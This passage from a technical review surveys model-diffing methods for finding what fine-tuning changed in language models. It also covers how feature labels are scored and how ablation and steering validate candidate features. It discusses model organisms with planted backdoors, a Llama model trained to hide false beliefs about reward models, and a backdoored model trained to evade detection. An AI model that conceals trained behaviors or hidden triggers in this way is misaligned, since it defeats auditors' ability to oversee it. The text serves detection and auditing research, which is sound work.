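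They tested ten organisms of the same four kinds. For each one, they took the three non-shared latents whose decoder norms differed most in the expected direction, examined the text that activated them, and used them to steer the model. In all ten organisms, at least one latent matched the planted behavior. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. Two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each by the paper's count, although its list for one of them includes five. The failures are false negatives, since the method missed a change that was there, but Kassem and colleagues call them false positives.

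Some of the latents also had an effect in the original model. For example, steering that model with the cake latent made it agree that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven. The emergent misalignment organisms had one latent that increased harmful answers and another that controlled refusal. The cat-preference latent was less precise. It activated on numbers and cat-related words, but steering the original model with it made its outputs affectionate toward dogs and elephants as well as cats.

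To compare the method with ADL, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 five text examples and two steered answers per organism and asked it to infer the fine-tuning objective. GPT-5.2's guesses earned about the same grades as ADL's on false facts and emergent misalignment, and lower grades on the cat preference. Both methods earned perfect grades on Taboo. The comparison is only approximate, because the ADL grades were the best reported for each task in the earlier study, where the agent could question the models. Kassem and colleagues also claim a lower total runtime, but their crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens, while ADL's average needs only 50,000 per model, so any time saved would have to come from the analysis afterwards.

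A method designed to detect small differences might also produce them where none exist. The researchers checked this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, and none passed the steering test. This rules out one serious flaw, but the test is easy because identical models compute identical activations on the same text, which leaves no difference for the added loss to fit. Two copies fine-tuned on different harmless data would be a harder test, because their activations would differ without any planted behavior.

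### Comparing next-token scores

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the two models' logits, the scores a model assigns to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. They run 1,000 web texts through both models and, at each of the first 30 positions, record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most with fine-tuning. They then list the tokens that appear most often in these sets. The method doesn't need access to the models' activations, but the two models must share a tokenizer.

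Logits can reveal changes that are too small to appear in the models' answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after an unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in 100,000. The model will still almost never write "cake" there, but the word's log-probability has risen by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. If that happens in many contexts, "cake" will be near the top of the list.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models whose fine-tuning data contained increasing amounts of unrelated text, up to twice as much as the false-fact documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led to better grades for the agent. However, all the models were versions of one organism, Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about cakes, and the researchers had explored Diff Mining's settings on one of those versions. They also used only the logit-lens part of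 ADL, although Patchscope had worked better in the original study. The results suggest that Diff Mining is more robust to diluted training data than the logit-lens part of ADL, but they don't show that it beats full ADL.

A harder model organism is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer. It was further trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.

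The choice of text affected which beliefs appeared. Multilingual text yielded color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and math problems yielded "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities. But the researchers already had a list of the beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but not what the model believed.

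A single list also mixes unrelated changes, so Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization to group tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, one group related to baking and another mostly to code. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents. That group accurately reflects the training data, but it is an artifact of how the researchers built the model.

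### Comparing only the answers

Outside researchers can often see only the answers a company's models give, not the models' activations or full logits. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for this situation. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users.

In the first method, a language model reads each pair of answers and describes how they differ. The method then clusters similar descriptions and summarizes each cluster as a hypothesis, for example that one model uses more tables. In the second method, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and an SAE on the reader's activations shows which latents are active more often for one model's answers. A language model turns those latents into hypotheses. The SAE never takes the activations of the compared models as input, so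 this tests two ways to analyze text, not whether access to the models' internals is useful.

Kempf and colleagues used three criteria to evaluate the hypotheses:

- **Generalization** is whether a hypothesis holds on 500 new prompts. A judge model decides whether it applies to a pair of answers and, if so, to which model. Frequency is the share of pairs where it applies, and accuracy is the share of those pairs where it points to the right model.
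- **Interestingness** is whether the difference is new or surprising. Three language models rate it from 1 to 5.
- **Abstraction level** is how general the description is, on the same scale. A very specific hypothesis may apply to only a few answers, while a very broad one, such as "gives better answers", isn't useful.

Frequency and accuracy need separate scores because a combined score can be the same for a hypothesis that rarely applies but is always right and one that always applies but is barely better than guessing. Suppose the score is the share of pairs where a hypothesis is right minus the share where it is wrong. A hypothesis that applies to 10 percent of pairs and is always right gets 10 points, and so does one that applies to every pair and is right 55 percent of the time (55 − 45 = 10).

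The two methods' hypotheses were similar in accuracy, frequency and interestingness, but the language model's were consistently more abstract. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that the preview version used tables to organize information, while the SAE-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count found tables in 13.9 percent of the preview version's answers and 0.7 percent of the stable version's.

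Both methods also detected the harmful advice from a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of the pairs. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Neither method worked on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its answers to the test prompts, so there was nothing in the text to find. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

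Internal access is probably most useful in such cases, where a model represents something that its answers rarely or never show. It also provides directions for steering. It is less clear how much internal access helps with more visible changes, because the agents without it in the ADL study could send at most 50 extra prompts, while Kempf and colleagues compared answers to 1,000. A fair test would run methods with and without internal access on the same organisms, using similar amounts of computation.

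### Scores per input and scores per model

The published results can't be combined into one ranking because each study measures success differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) examines this problem for backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. One earlier method, Watch the Weights, looks for directions in the difference between two models' weights and uses them to flag suspicious prompts. It is scored by the share of triggered prompts it catches at a given rate of false alarms, and its best result was 100 percent with fewer than 1 percent false alarms. ADL, by contrast, is graded on its description of a whole model.

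| Method | What it compares | What it returns | Unit that the study scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the Weights | Weights | Flagged prompts | A prompt |
| ADL | Average activations | Tokens and steered answers | A model |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations, through a dictionary | Latents | A model |
| Diff Mining | Logits | Ranked tokens | A token list, and a model |
| Comparison of answers | Text | Hypotheses | A hypothesis |

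No formula can convert a score per prompt into a score per model, because a monitor could flag every triggered prompt without anyone learning what the hidden behavior is, and an agent could describe the behavior perfectly without knowing which prompts trigger it. The two scores also have different sample sizes. Catching 990 of 1,000 triggered prompts in one model is strong evidence about that model, but it is only one case for estimating how many backdoored models the method would expose.

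Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore had each method produce ranked lists of tokens for the same backdoored models, and scored each method by how high its lists ranked a word that names the backdoor. This makes the methods comparable, but it requires knowing the word in advance and doesn't test ADL's steering or agent. It also works better for a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, which has an obvious target word, than for one that makes it comply with harmful requests.

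They also trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one version of the harmful-requests backdoor, words associated with refusal ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so their high rank was due to the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. Most of the studies above compare a suspect model only with its original, which can't distinguish the effects of a backdoor from those of fine-tuning in general.

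No method worked in every case. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the unmodified backdoors. But when the researchers trained a backdoored model to leave no trace on ordinary text, Diff Mining and ADL usually missed the backdoor, while comparing weights still detected it. Other modifications prevented the weight comparison from detecting the backdoor, but ADL and Diff Mining still found it. All the models were versions of one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the ranking of the methods could be different for other models.

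## Labelling, scoring and testing candidate features

Most diffing methods produce a list of candidates that someone still has to interpret. When the list contains thousands of latents, researchers usually have one language model write a label for each latent and another check the labels. They often use the results to choose which latents to test by steering, so an error can hide a real difference or draw attention to a false one.

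### Writing a label and testing it

Suppose a crosscoder has assigned a latent only to a chat model. Researchers run a collection of text through the model, record the latent's activation on every token, and select ten or twenty passages that activate it. A language model, the explainer, is given these passages with their activations and writes a label, a sentence or two describing what the passages have in common. Another model, the scorer, is given only the label and some new passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent.

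In this invented case, the latent's ten strongest activations all come from emails in which a company apologizes for a late delivery, so the explainer labels it "apologies from companies". But the latent also responds, though more weakly, to notices about canceled trains, closed offices and higher prices. It detects bad news from organizations in general, which can't be inferred from those ten examples.

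To test the label, the researchers give the scorer 100 held-out passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't:

| Activation of the latent | Passages | Passages the scorer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | 25 | 24 |
| Second quarter | 25 | 16 |
| Third quarter | 25 | 6 |
| Weakest quarter | 25 | 2 |
| None | 100 | 4 |

Precision is the share of accepted passages that activate the latent, 48/52 = 0.92. Recall is the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts, 48/100 = 0.48. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

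$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.92 \times 0.48}{0.92 + 0.48} \approx 0.63 .$$

If the researchers had tested the label only on the 25 passages in the strongest quarter and 25 passages without activation, the scorer would have accepted 24 from the first group and 1 from the second. Precision, recall and F1 would all have been 0.96. Choosing only strong activations for both the explainer and the test therefore hides the label's main fault.

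*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work on this choice. Labels written from the strongest examples are concise and specific but miss much of what activates a latent, while labels written from examples across the whole range can be too broad. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an explainer five examples from each quarter of the range, which would have included the canceled trains.

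Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and other passages also inflates its precision. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 ordinary passages activate the latent. The scorer would still accept 48 of those 100, but it would also accept 4 percent of the other 9,900, or 396. Precision would fall from 92 to 11 percent for the same label.

### What the common scores measure

The test above is a detection test, because the scorer classifies whole passages. In a fuzzing test, the scorer is given activating passages with some tokens marked, either those that activate the latent or others chosen at random, and predicts whether the marked tokens fit the label. A latent that activates only on the company's name in apology emails could score well on detection and badly on fuzzing. Kim and colleagues interpret that combination as a sign that the label describes the context but omits a pattern in the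 tokens.

Van der Ben and colleagues report both scores as an AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If the scorer can answer only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of positives it accepts and the share of negatives it rejects. The invented label gets (0.48 + 0.96)/2 = 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In a third test, simulation, the scorer predicts how strong the activations are, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

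A single score can't show whether the label or the latent is at fault. FADE, a framework that Puri and colleagues published in 2025, therefore uses four measures:

- **Clarity** is whether a language model can use the label to write new texts that activate the latent.
- **Responsiveness** is whether existing texts that express the labeled concept activate the latent more than other texts do.
- **Purity** is whether high activations occur only on the labeled concept.
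- **Faithfulness** is whether steering with the latent makes the concept appear in the model's output.

To compute purity, researchers sort passages by activation and have a scorer judge which ones express the concept. Suppose the three highest-ranked passages are a match, a non-match and a match, and no other passage matches. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. Purity is the average precision, 0.83. Company apologies activate the invented latent, so its label would do well on responsiveness, but other bad news also activates it, which would lower its purity.

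A high-scoring label doesn't show that the network learned the concept. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the latents still had labels that scored well. Random weights still give similar tokens similar activations, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to label. Running the same labeling procedure on a randomly initialized copy of the network would show how much of a score the text alone can produce.

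### How much the procedure affects the scores

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how label scores change when researchers vary the procedure. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 latents per experiment, and changed one choice at a time:

- **Text:** a mixed collection called the Pile, web pages from C4, Wikipedia, or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest.
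- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original label or one of three paraphrases.

They also compared three SAE designs. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. Their decomposition of the variance gives these shares, in percent:

| Model | Score | Text | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
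| Pythia-160M | Detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia-160M | Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | Purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus-8B | Detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus-8B | Fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B | Purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Some figures in the paper's main text differ somewhat, such as 59 percent for the draw in Pythia's simulation scores, but the pattern is the same, and the SAE design never accounts for more than 15 percent. If one paper reports better label scores for its SAE than another paper does, the difference could easily come from the text or the choice of passages.

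Scores should depend somewhat on the text, because a latent for legal citations should behave differently on computer code. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, so specialized latents can't explain all of the differences.

The shares add up to about 100 without any entry for real differences between latents. To compare those differences with the noise, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation:

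$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a latent}}} .$$

A value near 1 means that latents keep their scores when the procedure changes, and a value near 0 means that nearly all the variation is noise. For detection, the value was above 0.8 in both models when only the wording changed, but across draws it was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. For fuzzing, the values were just 0.24 and 0.27 even when only the wording changed, so fuzzing scores apparently depend on phrasing as well as meaning. For every score except fuzzing, the ten or twenty best latents in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

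For one Pythia latent, five draws produced nearly identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for scoring, not from unstable labels.

The result for simulation probably has an additional cause. The average simulation score over 239 Pythia latents was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each latent's passages were an independent random sample, sampling error should nearly cancel in an average over that many latents. Something that affected all the latents in a draw, perhaps how the researchers ran the scoring, must have shifted the average. The detection averages stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, so the evidence that detection scores are noisy for single latents is easier to trust.

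Repeating the draw and averaging the scores is an easy remedy. By a standard formula, the average of $k$ draws has a reliability of $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of one draw. Five draws would raise the reliability of Pythia's detection scores from 0.18 to 0.52 and that of Apertus's from 0.07 to about 0.28. A researcher who keeps every latent above a cutoff after a single draw is selecting partly at random, and may discard the one latent that represents a new behavior.

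### Finding out why a label failed

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that the latent has none. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive tool, to help people tell these cases apart. Three explainers labeled 16,384 latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and each label received three scores. Users then work through three stages: they compare latents with similar decoder vectors, judge the labels of the remaining latents, and look for the cause of each failure. Every latent ends up in one of five categories:

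| Category | What is wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Retrain the SAE |
| Well explained | Nothing | None needed |
| Missed syntax | The label omits a pattern in the spelling or form | Rewrite the label |
| Missed context | The label omits a topic, domain or tone | Rewrite the label |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Retrain the SAE or drop the latent |

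Any score computed on one latent at a time can miss splitting. One Gemma latent activated on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another activated only on "state". The label "references to 'state'" was accurate, but the boundary between the two latents was arbitrary. If the other model's SAE doesn't split these words, the "state" latent can have no match there, and its accurate label will make this look like a real difference between the models.

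Three interpretability researchers tried the tool. In about two hours each, they assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 latents by hand, and classifiers extended their judgments to the rest. To check the results, one of the paper's authors labeled 233 of the latents with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues compared the methods by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories:

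| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Rules based on scores alone | 0.36 |
| One researcher, including the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Three researchers combined | 0.62 |

The score-based rules recognized only 10 percent of the latents with noisy activation and classified 58 percent as well explained, while individual researchers recognized 67 to 87 percent. High label scores are therefore weak evidence that a latent has one coherent meaning. Human judgment helped mainly when people looked at the latents themselves. Their own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifiers' labels.

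The classifiers' weakness also affects the paper's broader finding. In all three researchers' results, 43 to 46 percent of the latents were labelled as noisy activation, but the classifiers assigned nearly all of those labels. The reference labels have limits too. They reflect one author's reading of the categories, and the tool had picked the latents they cover partly because they were hard to classify.

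Agreement among explainers is useful but can mislead. One researcher read the phrases the explainers agreed on before looking at the examples, and later had to reverse three judgments. The other two researchers formed their own views first and didn't have this problem.

### How false candidates get through

Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 latents, of which 100 are exclusive to one model. A filter finds 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The resulting list has 90 true candidates and 999 false ones, so only about 8 percent of the listed latents are exclusive, even though the filter classifies about 99 percent of all latents correctly.

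A second, independent filter with the same error rates would keep 81 of the true candidates and about 10 of the false ones, so 89 percent of the remaining candidates would be true ones. Independent here means that a false candidate that passed the first filter is no more likely than any other false candidate to pass the second.

Filters that use the same data rarely meet this condition. Suppose 500 of the 999 false candidates passed because the text lacked the contexts in which the other model uses the concept. A second filter on the same text will pass all 500 again, along with about 5 of the other 499. The list then has 81 true and 505 false candidates, so only 14 percent are true.

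The checks described so far differ in which shared errors they can catch. Latent scaling corrects misleading decoder norms, and training with a new seed exposes accidents of training, but neither addresses contexts missing from the text. The exclusivity score uses a separately trained map, but both the map and the crosscoder can fail on a rare concept.

Labeling doesn't test exclusivity. If 80 percent of both the true and the false candidates have good labels, a label filter reduces the true candidates from 90 to 72 and the false ones from 999 to 799, so the true share stays at 8 percent. The filtered list is easier to read, so it may seem more reliable than it is.

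Filters work best together when each removes a different kind of error. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, looked for latents that changed when developers trained language models to process images. They adapted each language model's SAE to the version that handles images, and for spatial reasoning they applied three filters:

- The latent is active more often on questions about position, such as what is left of a chair, than on general questions about images.
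- It is among the quarter of latents whose decoder vectors rotated most, and it is active on image questions.
- It stays active when a neutral prompt replaces the question, so it isn't just responding to words like "left".

For PaliGemma 2, the filters reduced about 416,000 latents to about 1,400. Batra and colleagues then removed selected latents' directions and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

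| Filters used | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (random latents) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Activity on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Activity and neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Activity and rotation | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All three | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the rotation filter, the method selected latents that the model needed for nearly everything. With the rotation filter but without the neutral prompts, it selected latents that hardly mattered. Only the full combination found latents with a large and specific effect.

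That effect is probably overstated. The −12.3 is an average over the ten latents in the paper's table of top results, which are ranked by this same drop, and each latent was tested on questions drawn from the examples that activated it most. A fair control would take the most damaging latents from an equally large random sample. A larger safety test suggests how much ranking matters. The best latent in each category lowered the attack success rate by 18 to 28 points, compared with an average of about 10 across all 1,061 candidates.

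As another control, Batra and colleagues trained an SAE on a different model, LLaVA-MORE, randomizing the SAE's starting weights rather than the network. With no earlier dictionary for comparison, they could select latents only by their activity on spatial questions. The top ten latents were active on every test example, and removing them had no effect.

### What removal and steering establish

Removing a latent, also called ablation, tests whether the model relies on it for a given set of inputs. Researchers can do this in two ways:

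$$h' = h - f d \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v ,$$

where $f$ is the latent's activation, $d$ its decoder vector and $v$ the same direction with length 1. Suppose $h$ is (3, 1), $d$ is (1, 0) and $f$ is 2. Subtracting the latent's contribution leaves (1, 1), while projecting out the direction leaves (0, 1). The projection also removes whatever other latents had added along that direction, so its effect can be larger than the latent's own. Batra and colleagues used projection at every layer.

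If removing a latent changes a behavior, the model was using something along that latent's direction. The change must be specific to that behavior to support this conclusion, since damaging a model will disrupt most behaviors. In the safety test, removing some latents made the model's output collapse instead of making the model refuse, and Batra and colleagues had to exclude those latents afterwards. If removing a latent changes nothing, the model may not use it, or other latents may serve the same function.

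Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce a behavior. It doesn't show that the model normally produces the behavior that way. Suppose a later layer makes the model refuse whenever

$$h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 > 2 ,$$

and that on all real prompts $h_1$ carries the signal for harmful requests while $h_2$ is zero. Adding 6 to $h_2$ on a harmless prompt brings the sum to 3, so the model refuses. But removing $h_2$ would never change a refusal, because it is always zero. The later layer happens to respond to a direction that the model doesn't use.

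Using both tests narrows down the explanation:

| Removal changes the behavior | Steering produces it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the direction, and it is enough on these prompts |
| No | Yes | The model doesn't normally use the direction, or has a backup |
| Yes | No | The model needs the direction together with others |
| No | No | The latent may only detect something, or the test chose the wrong behavior |

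For model diffing, researchers should run these tests in both models. The cake latent found by Kassem and colleagues also steered the original model, which shows that the original model could respond to the direction but not that it had been using it. Batra and colleagues also removed the ten spatial directions from an earlier PaliGemma 2 checkpoint that already processed images but had not been instruction-tuned. The average drop was 3 points before instruction tuning and 12 after it. The latent for "ahead of" had the same effect in both checkpoints, so its role evidently did not come from instruction tuning. The difference between the average drops is probably somewhat exaggerated because the researchers had ranked the latents by their effect after tuning.

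### A five-stage procedure

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes testing candidate features in a fixed order: state in advance what would count as success, extract the features, intervene on them, repeat the tests on different inputs, and measure how well the features work as monitors in practice. It demonstrates this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

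For each of the 16 names in the prompts, an SAE with 1,024 latents had at least one latent that was much more active when that name was the answer. Removing a name's latent lowered the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits, by an average of 0.67 from a typical value of about 3.8. The model was still right on 98 percent of prompts with fifteen such latents removed at once, which Munigety attributes to redundant pathways.

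That conclusion is too strong, because each latent affected almost only the prompts whose answer was the name it represented. Removing fifteen latents therefore usually removes only one or two relevant ones per prompt. A test of redundancy would remove many latents for the same name.

Munigety also reports that more selective latents had smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten latents, a correlation of that size would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

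In the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the sentences ("it was Tom who handed a drink to"). The latents were still strongly active, but the average effect of removing them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A latent can therefore pass the input test on new text even when its effect on the output has weakened. On names missing from the SAE's training data, three other latents filled this role instead, so the original list described the training prompts better than it described the model.

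The last stage is much weaker. The latents distinguished prompts where a name was the answer from prompts that did not contain the name, which a simple text search could also do. Munigety estimates that a monitor would save a customer-service operation 99 percent of the cost of such errors, but states that the prices and error rate behind that figure are assumptions. The model also answered essentially all the unmodified test prompts correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence that the monitor would catch real mistakes.

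The order of the stages is sensible, particularly the rule that a latent remains a candidate until an intervention supports it. But results from one small model and one sentence pattern aren't enough to establish that the procedure works in general. For comparing models, the procedure also needs a control with a second seed and a requirement to repeat each intervention in the other model. Without these, a latent could pass all five stages even if both models use it in the same way.
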